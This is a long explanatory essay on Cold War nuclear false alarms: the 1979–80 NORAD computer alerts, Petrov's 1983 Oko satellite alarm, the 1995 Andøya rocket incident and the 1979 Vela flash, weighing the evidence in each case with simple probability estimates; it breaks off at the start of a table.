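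### Which alarm woke Brzezinski?

The best-known story about these alarms has an uncertain date. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, writes in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979 in its 2012 posting, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980.

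Gates attributes the false alarm to exercise tapes, which fits November 1979. The hour and the numbers fit June 1980 better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and produced displays of 200 and 2,020. The National Security Archive's 2020 posting includes Odom's comment on the 3 June conference, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". The comment shows that he was on the line, but not that he woke anyone. If he wrote it to Brzezinski, to whom he addressed many such notes, it would be an odd message to send someone he had just telephoned three times.

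Recollections of Brzezinski's call may also merge several nights. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes a 4 a.m. call on 3 October 1979, when a radar indicated that a submarine's missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Hart and Goldwater trace that warning to an old rocket body falling out of orbit. June seems the more likely date for Brzezinski's call, but this is still a guess.

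### What exposed the error

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had recognised the June data as false within minutes, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the posts were receiving different numbers, and the numbers did not change as they would in an attack. On 3 June, for example, the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having hit when nothing had exploded.

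The order of detection could also expose a false warning. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes a threat assessment conference caused by a computer error in PARCS, a radar that would detect intercontinental missiles only near the end of their flight. An attack seemed very unlikely from the start because sensors that should have detected it earlier had not.

The strongest of the three clues in June was that the sensors showed no attack. Suppose that the satellites and radars together would miss a large attack once in 1,000 times, and that they almost always show nothing when a computer generates a false warning. Seeing nothing on the sensors then divides the odds of an attack by about 1,000. The other two clues depended on the fault producing random numbers. In November, by contrast, the test data had been written to resemble an attack, and as Wright points out, it appeared at all four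 command posts. The anomalies that Brown described to Carter all came from comparing the display with the sensors. If the officers had seen only NORAD's processed data, they would have had much less reason to doubt it.

### Why the alert continued

On 3 June NORAD reported no launches at the start of the incident, but the last alert ended 33 minutes later, partly because SAC's duty officer had separate instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of missile attack. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) explained that SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air, so the ones on the ground had to prepare to leave at the first warning, "however unlikely". The cost formula gives a very low threshold here, because starting the engines did little harm and losing the bombers would be disastrous.

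That reasoning supports starting the engines on 3 June, but it is harder to defend on 6 June, when SAC knew that NORAD's link had produced false numbers three days earlier and could check the satellite data directly. After the second alarm, the military changed the rule to require SAC to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data under most conditions. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC would also wait until NORAD expressed at least medium confidence or the direct data showed missiles.

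It is less clear why the Pentagon's duty officer raised the conference to the second level on 3 June, about nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false. Hart and Goldwater say he did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on nuclear forces who has reconstructed the incident, finds this too generous, since the officer could have ended it much earlier without involving more senior people. However, the numbers on the screens were still changing and NORAD could not see them, so the officer might reasonably have wanted a more formal answer than he had received.

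Convening a threat assessment conference to get that answer caused the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. The aircraft took off after NORAD had called the data false but before the formal "no", and stayed up for several hours.

Hart and Goldwater considered the engine starts "prudent", and no bomber taxied or took off. But such steps are more dangerous if the other side is watching. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it had been "fraught with a tremendous danger". In June, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw an American alert might raise their own, and whether the two sides could then react to each other. An official would not promise that this could not happen.

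### Thousands of conferences and no attack

In 1979 the posts held 1,544 routine missile display conferences and 78 to evaluate possible threats. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 for possible threats, bringing the total to 3,850 in 18 months. Four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none was an attack.

Like any run of anomalies without a known attack, this record sets only an upper bound on the rate. If p is the probability that a conference concerned a real attack, the bound is the value at which 3,850 conferences without one have a 5% chance:

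(1 − p)^3,850 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.0 / 3,850 ≈ 0.08%

The upper bound is therefore roughly 0.1%, but it depends heavily on which events an analyst counts. Most of the routine conferences concerned events that nobody thought threatening. Counting only the 147 possible threats raises the bound to about 2%. Neither total is closely comparable to the June alarms, because every routine conference followed a real physical signal or a change to the sensors. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false data from its computers and communications equipment, though its spokesmen estimated two or three cases a year.

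An analyst cannot apply the 0.1% bound during a crisis. The number of conferences depended mainly on how sensitive the sensors were. More sensitive satellites might have doubled the number of conferences, which would have halved the bound without any change in Soviet intentions. The record is almost useless as a measure of those intentions, because even if attacks occurred at an average rate of two a year, there would be a 5% chance of none in 18 months. All 3,850 conferences also took place while Soviet leaders had apparently not decided to attack, and a decision to attack would have changed the odds for every warning that followed.

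In a crisis, officers would have to rely much more on the sensors. Suppose they thought a warning had a 10% chance of being real. If the satellites and radars then detected nothing, and this again divided the odds by 1,000, the probability would fall to about 0.01%. Even frightened officers would have good reason to wait, provided that the sensors were working and nothing else was in the sky.

That second condition does not always hold. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, describes Soviet missile launches from near the Kuril Islands on the night of 14 March 1980. They were part of troop training, but one had a possible track covering Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the false 2s had begun that night instead of eleven weeks later, the satellites would have been detecting real missiles at the same time.

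### False data as a weapon

Hart and Goldwater were impressed by how quickly the controllers recognised the error, but noted "an air of confusion" afterwards. They asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack if false data had come first. An adversary able to insert such data might only need to keep officers searching for a computer fault while real missiles approached, rather than make the United States believe in an imaginary attack. The conference on 3 June ended 32 minutes after the first false display, slightly longer than the flight time of an intercontinental missile.

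Repeated false warnings could also help an attacker. After the June alarms, Brown told Carter he was determined not to let them "cause a real alarm to be ignored". A skilled insertion of false data would probably look like the November accident, in which every command post saw the same plausible numbers.

The senators offered no evidence that anyone had tried this, and the direct sensor feeds would have made it difficult, since real missiles would soon have appeared on them. The worry is reasonable, but training officers to expect an attack that begins with stray data gives them a reason to treat the next faulty chip as the start of a war.

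### Did the safeguards work?

Brown assured Carter that human safeguards "will catch all false-alerts" and that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater agreed that people had correctly identified the computers' errors, and denied that the June incidents had brought the country close to nuclear war. They seem right about the events themselves, since no president had to make a decision and the officers judged each warning correctly.

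The record is too short to support the word "all". Staff caught six false warnings out of six, counting November, the two March tests and the three alarms of May and June. Even if the safeguards failed in 39% of such cases, they would have a 5% chance of working six times in a row. Brown was less confident in private. In a memo of 7 June he called the situation "very serious", and in July he warned that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

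In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan rejects the official optimism about the false alarms. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he considers them "normal accidents", failures to be expected in a system whose many parts interact in ways its designers did not foresee. He argues that similar false warnings could have turned out worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. He also argues that officials were reluctant to admit organisational failings, so they blamed cheap chips and careless individuals and learned too little.

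Several details support him. The message that carried the false 2s was meant to make the system more reliable by testing the circuits. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. In a memo published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, an official objected to a study of the warning system proposed in 1980, saying it could lead to "debates we cannot win". Brown wanted the repairs made with as little publicity as possible.

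Sagan's charge that officials were slow to learn is only partly fair. No fighters took off in June, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that on 6 June officers did not escalate the incident to a threat assessment conference. NORAD removed missile counts from the test message, added checks for corrupted messages, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. It also got the separate test facility, which, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, should prevent accidents like the one in November. These repairs were useful, but each addressed a fault that had already occurred, and the precautions taken after November could not prevent the chip failure in the communications equipment in June.

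Podvig is more concerned with the people Brown trusted to catch the errors. In June they could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, but they still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists told them what to do when missiles appeared on it. The checklists gave an officer no way to declare that he distrusted the display and would disregard it. Podvig also argues that officers who work under procedures that assume an attack may come at any minute will absorb that assumption into their own judgement.

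Podvig then asks what would happen if the screen showed an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. In 1980 SAC could call NORAD, where staff could look at the sensor displays and answer with confidence. If the staff taking such a call did not know how the AI system had reached its conclusion, they might be unable to say whether the warning was real. Podvig therefore thinks that keeping a human in the loop guarantees little. He considers the design of the network and the assumptions behind it more important, though he allows that an operator can help by reasoning about the warning itself, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov apparently did in 1983.

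He may understate how much the officers' judgement achieved in June, since no bomber took off. His warning about AI is stronger for the November alarm than for the June one. A mistaken AI assessment would probably be coherent, and every command post might receive the same one, so officers would lack two of the three clues they had in June. They could still check the assessment against the satellites and radars, but only if the designers had given them separate access to the sensor data and the procedures allowed time to use it.

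## Missile warnings in Moscow: sunlit clouds in 1983 and a research rocket in 1995

In June 1980, a faulty chip apparently put false missile counts on American screens, but officers could check them against satellites, which had detected no launches. Soviet officers had no such check on the night of 26 September 1983, because the false alarm came from the satellites. In January 1995, Russian radars correctly detected a rocket off Norway, and officers had to judge what kind it was.

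### How Oko looked for missiles

The Soviet Union's first early-warning satellites belonged to a system called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". Each carried a telescope with an infrared detector that could pick up the heat of a missile's exhaust. But clouds and ground reflect so much infrared sunlight that Oko's detectors could not pick out a plume against the Earth. The designers therefore had the satellites view the American missile fields from the side, so that a rising missile would have black space behind it.

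*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) explains how the satellites could see missiles against the background of space. Each satellite circled the Earth twice a day on an elongated orbit, at altitudes from about 600 km to about 39,700 km. Once a day it reached its highest point over northern Europe, from where the missile fields appeared near the edge of the Earth's disc. A missile's engines burn out more than 100 km up. At that point, the satellite sees the missile against space if its line of sight slopes down by less than about 12 degrees. Each satellite had such a view for about six hours a day, so four were just enough to keep a constant watch.

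A second safeguard was the choice of wavelength. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, believe that the detectors accepted only narrow bands near 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, where the hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in exhaust radiate strongly. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb sunlight at those wavelengths. Light reflected from low cloud near the Earth's edge travelled a long slanting path through the air, so little of it would reach the satellite. The air also hid the missile for about the first minute of flight, until it had climbed 10 to 15 km (at the shorter wavelength) or 30 to 40 km (at the longer).

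The orbits are well documented because anyone with tracking data can calculate them, but the wavelengths are inferred from physics and from what the United States has published about its own satellites.

Oko went on combat duty in 1982. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says it was not fully ready, and the satellites' record supports this. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The satellites carried explosive charges that went off if a satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 destroyed themselves this way.

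### The clouds over Montana

According to Forden and colleagues, the satellite watching the United States that night was Cosmos 1382, which was near the top of its orbit above northern Europe, where it was dark. They say a line from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, extended into space, would have met the Sun at the moment the alarm sounded.

They suggest that scattered high clouds lay over Malmstrom, which would have defeated both safeguards. High clouds sit above most of the absorbing air, so much more of the reflected sunlight would have reached the satellite. Clouds usually scatter light in all directions, but near the equinox the Sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. The grazing view, which normally suppressed reflections, would then have produced an intense one. As different clouds caught the light in turn, the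 computer would have counted one launch after another.

Other sources support parts of this account. The *Washington Post*, as quoted in Sweeney's *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022), reported that a Soviet investigation blamed sunlight reflected from cloud tops. Podvig reports that the alarm was later attributed to software that handled such reflections badly, and according to the AI Incident Database, programmers then rewrote the software. But Forden and colleagues describe the presence of clouds over Malmstrom as a "guess" and cite no weather report.

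The time of day also counts against level cloud tops acting as a mirror. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, it is early afternoon in Montana, where the Sun near the equinox is 35 to 40 degrees above the southern horizon. A level mirror reflects light upwards at the same angle it arrived, so a flat cloud top would have sent the sunlight well above the satellite, which was low in the northern sky. The reflecting surfaces would have had to tilt by more than 10 degrees to hit it. Sunlight glancing off uneven cloud is still the most likely cause, but the alignment was probably less exact than the published reconstruction implies.

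The next year, the Soviet Union stationed a backup satellite over the Atlantic, where it viewed the missile fields from a different direction. Forden and colleagues cite this decision as further support, but it is weak evidence because Podvig's history shows that the Soviet Union had registered the position in 1981 and had planned to start using it in 1982. The alarm may have sped up the plan, but it did not cause it.

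If a second satellite had viewed Montana from a different angle and detected nothing, that would have been the best evidence available in the bunker that the alarm was false. It is unclear whether a second satellite was in position. Forden and colleagues write of nine satellites in orbit, but Podvig's list of launches and failures implies that only seven were working that night. At six hours each, seven satellites provide 42 hours of viewing a day, or fewer than two satellites at a time on average.

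### Five launches on the screen

Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, was in charge overnight at Serpukhov-15, the control centre south-west of Moscow. He was a software engineer who mostly refined Oko's programs and also took regular shifts. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the United States was preparing to station new nuclear missiles in Europe.

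A siren went off and a red screen showed the word "launch". Four more launch warnings followed. According to the Sun Journal, Petrov shouted at his staff to sit down and get on with their work, and he later told a reporter that his legs felt like cotton. Shipler (2022) describes him with a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other, trying for five minutes to make sense of the warnings before he decided they were false.

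The computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, as Podvig explains on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), and Petrov then telephoned his superiors to say that it was false. The Sun Journal also reports the call. These accounts contradict Sweeney's, in which Petrov chose not to notify his superiors.

Petrov could not be sure he was right until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed and none had. His superiors first praised him and then interrogated him repeatedly. He eventually received a reprimand for errors in the logbook. He believed the investigators wanted to blame a person to avoid admitting that the system had gone into service too early.

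### How good were Petrov's reasons?

RFE/RL lists the three reasons usually attributed to Petrov: there were only five missiles, the system was new and he did not entirely trust it, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Shipler says he put the odds of an attack at 50-50. It isn't clear whether this was his estimate before or after considering these reasons, but even odds are a convenient starting point for testing each one.

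"When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," Petrov told the *Washington Post*. The strength of this argument depends on how the Americans would have attacked. Suppose that the probability of an attack was 50% before counting the missiles, and that half of all false alarms of this kind would show five launches or fewer. If only 1% of real attacks would start that way, the likelihood ratio is 1/50, and the probability of an attack falls to about 2%. If 30% of them would, the ratio is 3/5, and the probability falls only to about 38%. Petrov could not tell from the screen which figure was right. He relied on his briefings, where he had been told many times that an American attack would be massive.

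The briefings were probably correct, but a small opening salvo could have made sense, since a few missiles might destroy command posts or blind radars before the main attack. Oko also watched only the land-based missile fields, because its designers had deliberately left submarines out. The screen therefore showed five launches from American soil but would not have shown any from the sea.

Petrov's distrust of the system was a better reason to doubt the alarm. Suppose the chance of an American attack in any one year was 1%, and that Oko would detect nine attacks out of ten. If a mature system produced one convincing false alarm every ten years, about 8% of its alarms would be real. If a new one produced a false alarm every year, less than 1% would be. Petrov didn't need to know anything about American strategy to reason this way, and because he had worked on the software, he was unusually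 well placed to judge how far to trust it. But his distrust also weakens his first reason. A system that could report launches that had not happened might also miss some that had, so the count of five was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it seemed.

The lack of radar detections was very weak evidence when Petrov made his decision. The radars could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon, which gave about 15 minutes' warning, compared with about 30 from the satellites. For roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack, the radars would have detected nothing, just as in a false alarm, so the likelihood ratio was 1. Petrov decided after about five minutes. Physics Today notes that the radars would have picked up incoming missiles only "minutes later", but many retellings treat the lack of detections as confirmation of a false alarm from the start.

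Later, the radars' silence became good evidence against an attack. If the radars would have detected 95% of attacks by the twentieth minute, their silence at that point would have lowered the probability of an attack from 50% to about 5%. That detection rate is more plausible for a large attack than a small one. Podvig (2003) writes in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* that the radar network had gaps to the north and north-west, which mattered little against hundreds of missiles because some radar would have detected part of the attack. Five missiles might have gone undetected. If the radars had only a 60% chance of detecting so few, their silence would have left the probability at 29%.

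Petrov was right, but on weaker evidence than people usually assume. If he still thought the odds were even when he called, he sounded surer than he was. That can be defensible when falsely reporting an attack would do far more harm than missing a real one. Whether that was true in 1983 depends on what his superiors were prepared to do with the report.

### Would Moscow have launched?

In the popular account, one officer prevented a nuclear war. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) says his conduct "almost certainly averted a nuclear disaster". An EA Forum page repeats a description of it as "the most important decision of all time".

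These claims assume that the Soviet Union practised launch on warning, firing its missiles as soon as its sensors indicated an attack and before any warheads landed. Podvig denies this on his website, writing that Soviet forces expected to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. During the 1980s they were moving towards a quicker response, in which they would launch some missiles while others were being destroyed, but even then the leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A satellite alarm, he writes, could have triggered at most a preliminary command that readied the forces to retaliate.

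The alarm had to pass at least three more levels after Petrov's centre: the command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that someone at one of these levels would have recognised the alarm as false.

His 2003 article explains why Western observers believed otherwise. In the 1970s the Soviet Union built a warning system and put much of its effort into land-based missiles with several warheads each. These were vulnerable in their silos, so they seemed useful only for striking first or launching on warning. But Soviet planners expected any nuclear war to follow a "period of tensions" lasting hours or days, rather than begin with a surprise attack. That period would give them time to raise the alert and protect their forces.

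The autumn of 1983 was tense, but Soviet leaders may not have expected an attack. Drawing on Warsaw Pact archives, the historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that they never believed Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held that November, was cover for a surprise attack. He cites a 1981 conversation in which Yuri Andropov, who was the Soviet leader by 1983, told the head of East German intelligence that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one. Andropov also worried that miscalculation could lead to war, so the remark does not show how he would have reacted to a warning of five missiles.

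Podvig's account of Soviet procedure is persuasive, but "certain" is too strong. A plan to wait for explosions would have been very hard to follow if the General Staff had believed that missiles were 20 minutes away. He acknowledges that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. The preliminary command was also dangerous, because the Americans might have detected Soviet forces preparing and prepared their own. Experts have found the subject hard to settle. The 2000 article, which Podvig helped to write, called it unclear who had authority to launch in 1983 and warned that the danger of an accidental war might be greater than ever as Russia's sensors decayed. Two years later, writing alone, he concluded that the decay was very unlikely to raise the risk, because the Soviet military had never relied heavily on the sensors.

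Petrov probably spared his superiors several minutes of severe stress and removed a small chance of a far worse outcome. If the Soviet Union would have waited for explosions before retaliating, missing a real warning would have deprived it of little more than preparation time. That makes his decision to call the alarm false on uncertain evidence easier to justify. He apparently never claimed to have saved the world. A semi-official Russian history records that the defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer, although it dates the episode to July.

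### The rocket from Andøya

Shortly before sunrise on 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian early-warning radars detected the rocket and tracked its actual path, so any mistake was about what kind of rocket it was.

Scientists had launched many rockets from Andøya, but the Black Brant had four stages and was unusually similar to a Trident, the nuclear missile carried by American submarines. Forden and colleagues compared the two flights. The Black Brant's first two stages fell away too low for the radars to detect. The third burned out below the radar horizon but coasted up behind the fourth, trailing it by about the same distance as a Trident's discarded first stage would trail the missile. The fourth stage then reached a speed and height close to those of a Trident's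 second stage, and the nose cone came off at about the same point as a Trident's would. Forden and colleagues think it nearly certain that the radars' computers were programmed to sound an alarm at this sequence.

The lone rocket was heading away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could have blinded the radars to any missiles that followed. Slides by Postol (2022) show how such an explosion could "screen" an incoming attack. Petrov had reasoned that five missiles were too few for a real attack. Officers who feared a blinding strike would have found a single rocket less reassuring than Petrov found his five, because one missile makes sense as an opening strike if its purpose is to hide the others.

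This time the satellites could help, because Russia had a full set in orbit. Forden and colleagues conclude that Russia's leaders almost certainly knew that no missiles had left the American fields. An attacker would also have gained little by blinding the radars while the satellites still worked. In a later paper for the Cato Institute, Forden counts 1995 as one of three false alerts in which satellite data reassured leaders, and 1983 as the one false alert that satellites caused.

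The satellite data, however, were reassuring only about land-based missiles. Suppose an officer thought there was a 10% chance of an attack and half of all attacks would come from submarines alone. Learning that the missile fields were quiet would lower his estimate only to 5.3%. If he thought 95% of attacks would include land-based missiles, it would fall to about 0.6%. The same data could therefore reassure one officer but not another. Forden and colleagues suggest that this gap in coverage may explain why the alert reportedly lasted for about ten minutes, until the rocket was near the top of its flight. A Trident missile fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected it.

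How close Russia came to a decision is still disputed. Forden and colleagues write that President Boris Yeltsin took part in assessing the alarm and in the decision not to retaliate. Their wording assumes that retaliation was being considered, but they cite no order to the missile forces. Sweeney, following the broadcaster PBS, says that Russia went on high alert. Podvig (2004), in *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, is more cautious, noting that Russia has never officially released the details. He thinks the alarm had probably reached the top of the command before officers recognised the rocket as harmless.

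The Russian military insisted that the system had worked as it should and stopped the alarm at the right time, while many people abroad saw another narrow escape. The two views conflict less than they appear to, since a president who waits after hearing of an ambiguous launch is following a sound procedure, but that procedure still put Yeltsin under pressure because of a research rocket. The limited public evidence does not show that he was close to ordering a launch. It is also a very weak guide to what he would have done if the satellites had been out of action, or if relations with the United States had been as bad as in 1983.

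### Launch notification and its limits

Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. If they had known that a rocket would leave Andøya that morning, its appearance would not have surprised them. A notice gives the place and expected time of a launch, and a real attack would match both only by coincidence. If the chance of that coincidence were 1 in 1,000, a matching notice would divide the odds of an attack by about 1,000. Unlike the solar flare of 1967, a notice can be part of a deception, since a government could in principle announce a research rocket and launch a missile. If the notice also described the rocket and its course, the crews could partly check for this by comparing the description with the radar track.

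The harder part is getting the information to the people who need it. The solar forecasters of 1967 worked in the same complex as the commanders they advised, but a diplomatic notice has to pass from a ministry to the military and then to the shift on duty. It is useless if anyone along the way fails to pass it on.

Launch notification could not have helped Petrov, because there was no launch to announce. He needed credible assurance that nothing had taken off. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1998 to work towards a joint centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would sit in one room and could see each other's warning displays. The two countries ran a version of it over the New Year of 2000, when many people feared computer failures.

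Forden doubts that such a centre can do its job, because the Russians may not believe American data in a crisis. The objection is serious because a government planning a surprise attack would also send reassuring data, so an American display showing no launches would be almost as likely during an attack as during a false alarm. Forden and colleagues mention that each country could put cameras at the other's missile fields. The images might be harder to fake, but the cameras would not cover submarines. Forden would rather help Russia repair its own satellites, so that its officers would have evidence that did not come from an adversary.

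Russia has struggled to keep those satellites working. A fire at the control centre in May 2001 left the country without any satellite warning for almost four months. In Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive*, a March 2025 post reported that the current generation seemed to be down to three satellites, and a December 2025 post described the space segment as "not in good shape".

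## The 1979 Vela flash: a possible nuclear test that was never settled

In September 1979, an American satellite recorded what looked like a nuclear explosion somewhere in the far southern oceans. The two main suspects, Israel and South Africa, had both joined a 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. US officials never agreed whether a government had secretly broken the treaty or the ageing satellite had produced a false alarm.

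The satellite, Vela 6911, was one of a series that the United States had launched to watch for nuclear tests. It had been in orbit since May 1969, about 110,000 km up, and had outlived its design life by more than two years. At 00:53 Universal Time on 22 September, two of its sensors recorded a double flash of light. Air Force technicians in Florida noticed the signal during a routine readout.

### Why a nuclear explosion flashes twice

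The fullest public analysis of the signal is *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017), by Christopher Wright of UNSW Canberra and Lars-Erik De Geer, formerly of the Swedish Defence Research Agency. They explain how a nuclear explosion produces a double flash. Within a microsecond, the bomb turns into plasma at about 10 million kelvin. Its X-rays heat the nearby air to about a million kelvin, and the fireball drives a shock front outwards. The fireball first brightens because its surface is growing, then dims because the surface is cooling. The shocked air is opaque at first and hides the hotter gas inside, but as it cools further it becomes transparent, and light from the interior escapes in a second peak.

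The second peak lasts about 100 times as long as the first and contains 99% of the energy. Bigger explosions go through these stages more slowly, so the timing indicates the size of the bomb. On 22 September the light reached its minimum between the peaks at 5 milliseconds and its second peak at 53 milliseconds, which suggests a yield of one or two kilotons. Some natural events are as brief as the first pulse and others are as long and bright as the second, but none is known to produce both.

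Sensors called bhangmeters recorded the flash. Each uses a silicon photodiode to measure brightness over time, and starts recording when the light is bright enough and brightens fast enough. Vela 6911 had two, about 30 cm apart, one more sensitive than the other.

The satellite's other sensors provided little further evidence. Its sensor for electromagnetic pulse, the burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion, had failed. Other radiation detectors pointed away from the Earth to detect explosions in space. A third optical sensor, designed to locate a flash, did not trigger because the light was too faint, so the explosion, if there was one, could have been anywhere in an area several thousand kilometres across.

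Two other working Velas did not record the flash, and neither did two newer satellites with bhangmeters whose view partly overlapped. This is only weak evidence against a test, since the flash may have been outside their view or under the thick cloud that covered much of the region.

### Forty-one correct detections

According to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006), Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before this one, 12 of them on Vela 6911, and later evidence had confirmed that all 41 were nuclear explosions. That record doesn't settle the case, because even if 7% of double flashes were false, there would be a 5% chance of getting 41 real ones in a row.

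The record also dates from a time when tests were common. France and China carried out 20 atmospheric tests between mid-1972 and March 1978 alone, and when they are that frequent, most double flashes will come from real tests even if the sensors are sometimes wrong. By 1979 only China still tested openly in the atmosphere, so a flash in the far south had to be either a secret test or something that looked like one. As far as anyone knew, the Velas had never recorded either.

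If a secret test takes place within view of the satellites once in 20 years, and something else imitates a bomb's double flash once in 50, the odds that a given double flash is a test are 5 to 2, or 71%. With the rates swapped, the probability is 29%. Bhangmeters had been watching the Earth from orbit for only about 12 years, which was too short a time to rule out either pair of rates.

### Two sensors that disagreed

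The main argument against a test was a mismatch between the two bhangmeters. An explosion 110,000 km away should look the same to two sensors 30 cm apart, so whenever one repeats an earlier reading, the other should too. The scientists the White House asked to review the case plotted one sensor's readings against the other's. For the 12 earlier explosions, the points stayed on a narrow curve as the light rose and fell. The first pulse of 22 September followed the same curve, but in the second pulse the more sensitive bhangmeter recorded too much light relative to the other. A sunlit object a few metres from the satellite could have that effect, because each sensor would see it from a different angle.

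Twelve explosions are a small sample, though. If 22% of real explosions produced such a mismatch, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in 12.

Wright and De Geer think the satellite may have caused the mismatch. A bhangmeter normally cancels the steady background of sunlight reflected from the Earth. Once it triggers, it stops cancelling, and any change in the background as the satellite rotates is added to the signal. In confirmed explosions this usually became noticeable after about 100 milliseconds, and the White House panel cut off its 12 comparison curves at that point. During a French test in July 1974, the two sensors diverged much as they did in 1979, but later, after about 100 milliseconds. Tests on Vela 6911 after the September flash showed the background changing much sooner than normal, once within 2 milliseconds of the trigger. G. H. Mauth of Sandia National Laboratories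 had proposed this explanation in May 1980.

Nobody could check the mismatch against a recent explosion. From July 1972 to March 1978, a memory fault deleted the second half of every bhangmeter record on Vela 6911, the part of the record where the 1979 mismatch appeared. After the fault cleared, the satellite detected only one confirmed explosion before September 1979, and it was too faint to trigger the less sensitive bhangmeter. Laser tests showed that the sensors worked normally, but a laser pulse of about a millisecond is a poor substitute for a flash lasting hundreds of milliseconds. The panel's report did not mention the memory fault, an omission that Wright and De Geer reasonably call a significant oversight.

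So the mismatch is still evidence against a test, though weaker than the panel thought. The later trials show that the background could have changed early on 22 September, but they don't establish whether it did.

### The panel and its meteoroid

Apart from hundreds of thousands of triggers from lightning and cosmic rays, the Vela satellites had recorded roughly a hundred flashes that nobody could explain, which analysts called the zoo. Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, appointed eight scientists to find out whether a natural event or a technical fault could have caused the September signal. Jack Ruina, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT, chaired the panel, and its members included the physicists Richard Garwin, Luis Alvarez and Wolfgang Panofsky. In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear explosion" and was more likely a zoo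 event.

The panel gave no probability, but one member told *Science* that the group had begun at 4 to 1 in favour of an explosion and ended at 4 to 1 against. For that change to be justified, the evidence they saw in between, taken together, must have been 16 times as probable without an explosion as with one.

The panel suggested that a small meteoroid might have caused the signal by striking the satellite and knocking off a cloud of fragments. The first few fragments would catch the sunlight as they crossed the sensors' view and produce the short pulse, and the slower bulk of the debris would produce the long one. The two sensors would record the fragments differently because they were close. The panel cited as support Pioneer 10, a space probe whose optical meteoroid detector had triggered about a hundred times as often as its impact detector. The panel apparently attributed the extra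 flashes to sunlit debris from impacts too small for the impact detector to register.

Nobody modelled this collision, and Wright and De Geer give good reasons to doubt it. Solar panels covered 24 of the satellite's 26 faces, and only the six next to the bhangmeters could send debris straight into their view. When something hits a brittle solar panel at several kilometres a second, up to 90% of the debris comes off at right angles to the surface, here away from the sensors. The rest sprays out as hundreds or thousands of particles, and there is no obvious reason they would leave a gap between two pulses. Fragments crossing at a low angle would pass within 1.5 metres of the bhangmeters, too close for both to record nearly identical first pulses, as they did. The Pioneer data were also controversial, because nobody had worked out the orbit of a single meteoroid from them.

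A single fragment explains the two recordings no better. Mission Research Corporation, an Air Force contractor, could reproduce both only by assuming a grain about a millimetre across that started about 2 metres from the satellite, drifted at 1 metre a second, turned slowly and had a reflecting facet 5 micrometres wide. It called this "conceivable, but so improbable as to stress reason".

These objections are strong evidence against the meteoroid explanation, but weaker evidence against the panel's broader claim that the flash belonged to the zoo, since that claim doesn't require a known cause. Wright and De Geer also estimate how unusual the flash would be as a zoo signal. They multiply the share of zoo signals that were about as faint (39 of 83) by the share that lasted more than 100 milliseconds (3 of 83) and get 1.7%. They then say that such a signal should occur once in about 5,000 zoo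 events, or almost 1,400 years of observation by one sensor. This looks like an arithmetical mistake, because 1.7% is one in 59, and at the recorded rate of 83 signals in 22.8 sensor-years, one sensor would record 59 signals in about 16 years.

Their case is stronger without that calculation. In the available records, no zoo signal has a first pulse like that of a nuclear explosion, and none shows a double pulse on both sensors with the right timing and brightness. That makes the September flash very unusual for a zoo event, though it is hard to say how unusual because nobody knows what produces the others.

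### What the government's specialists concluded

Most specialists inside the government and its laboratories disagreed with the panel. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (National Security Archive, Burr and Cohen, 2016) describes the main assessments.

| Who and when | Conclusion | Stated odds |
|---|---|---|
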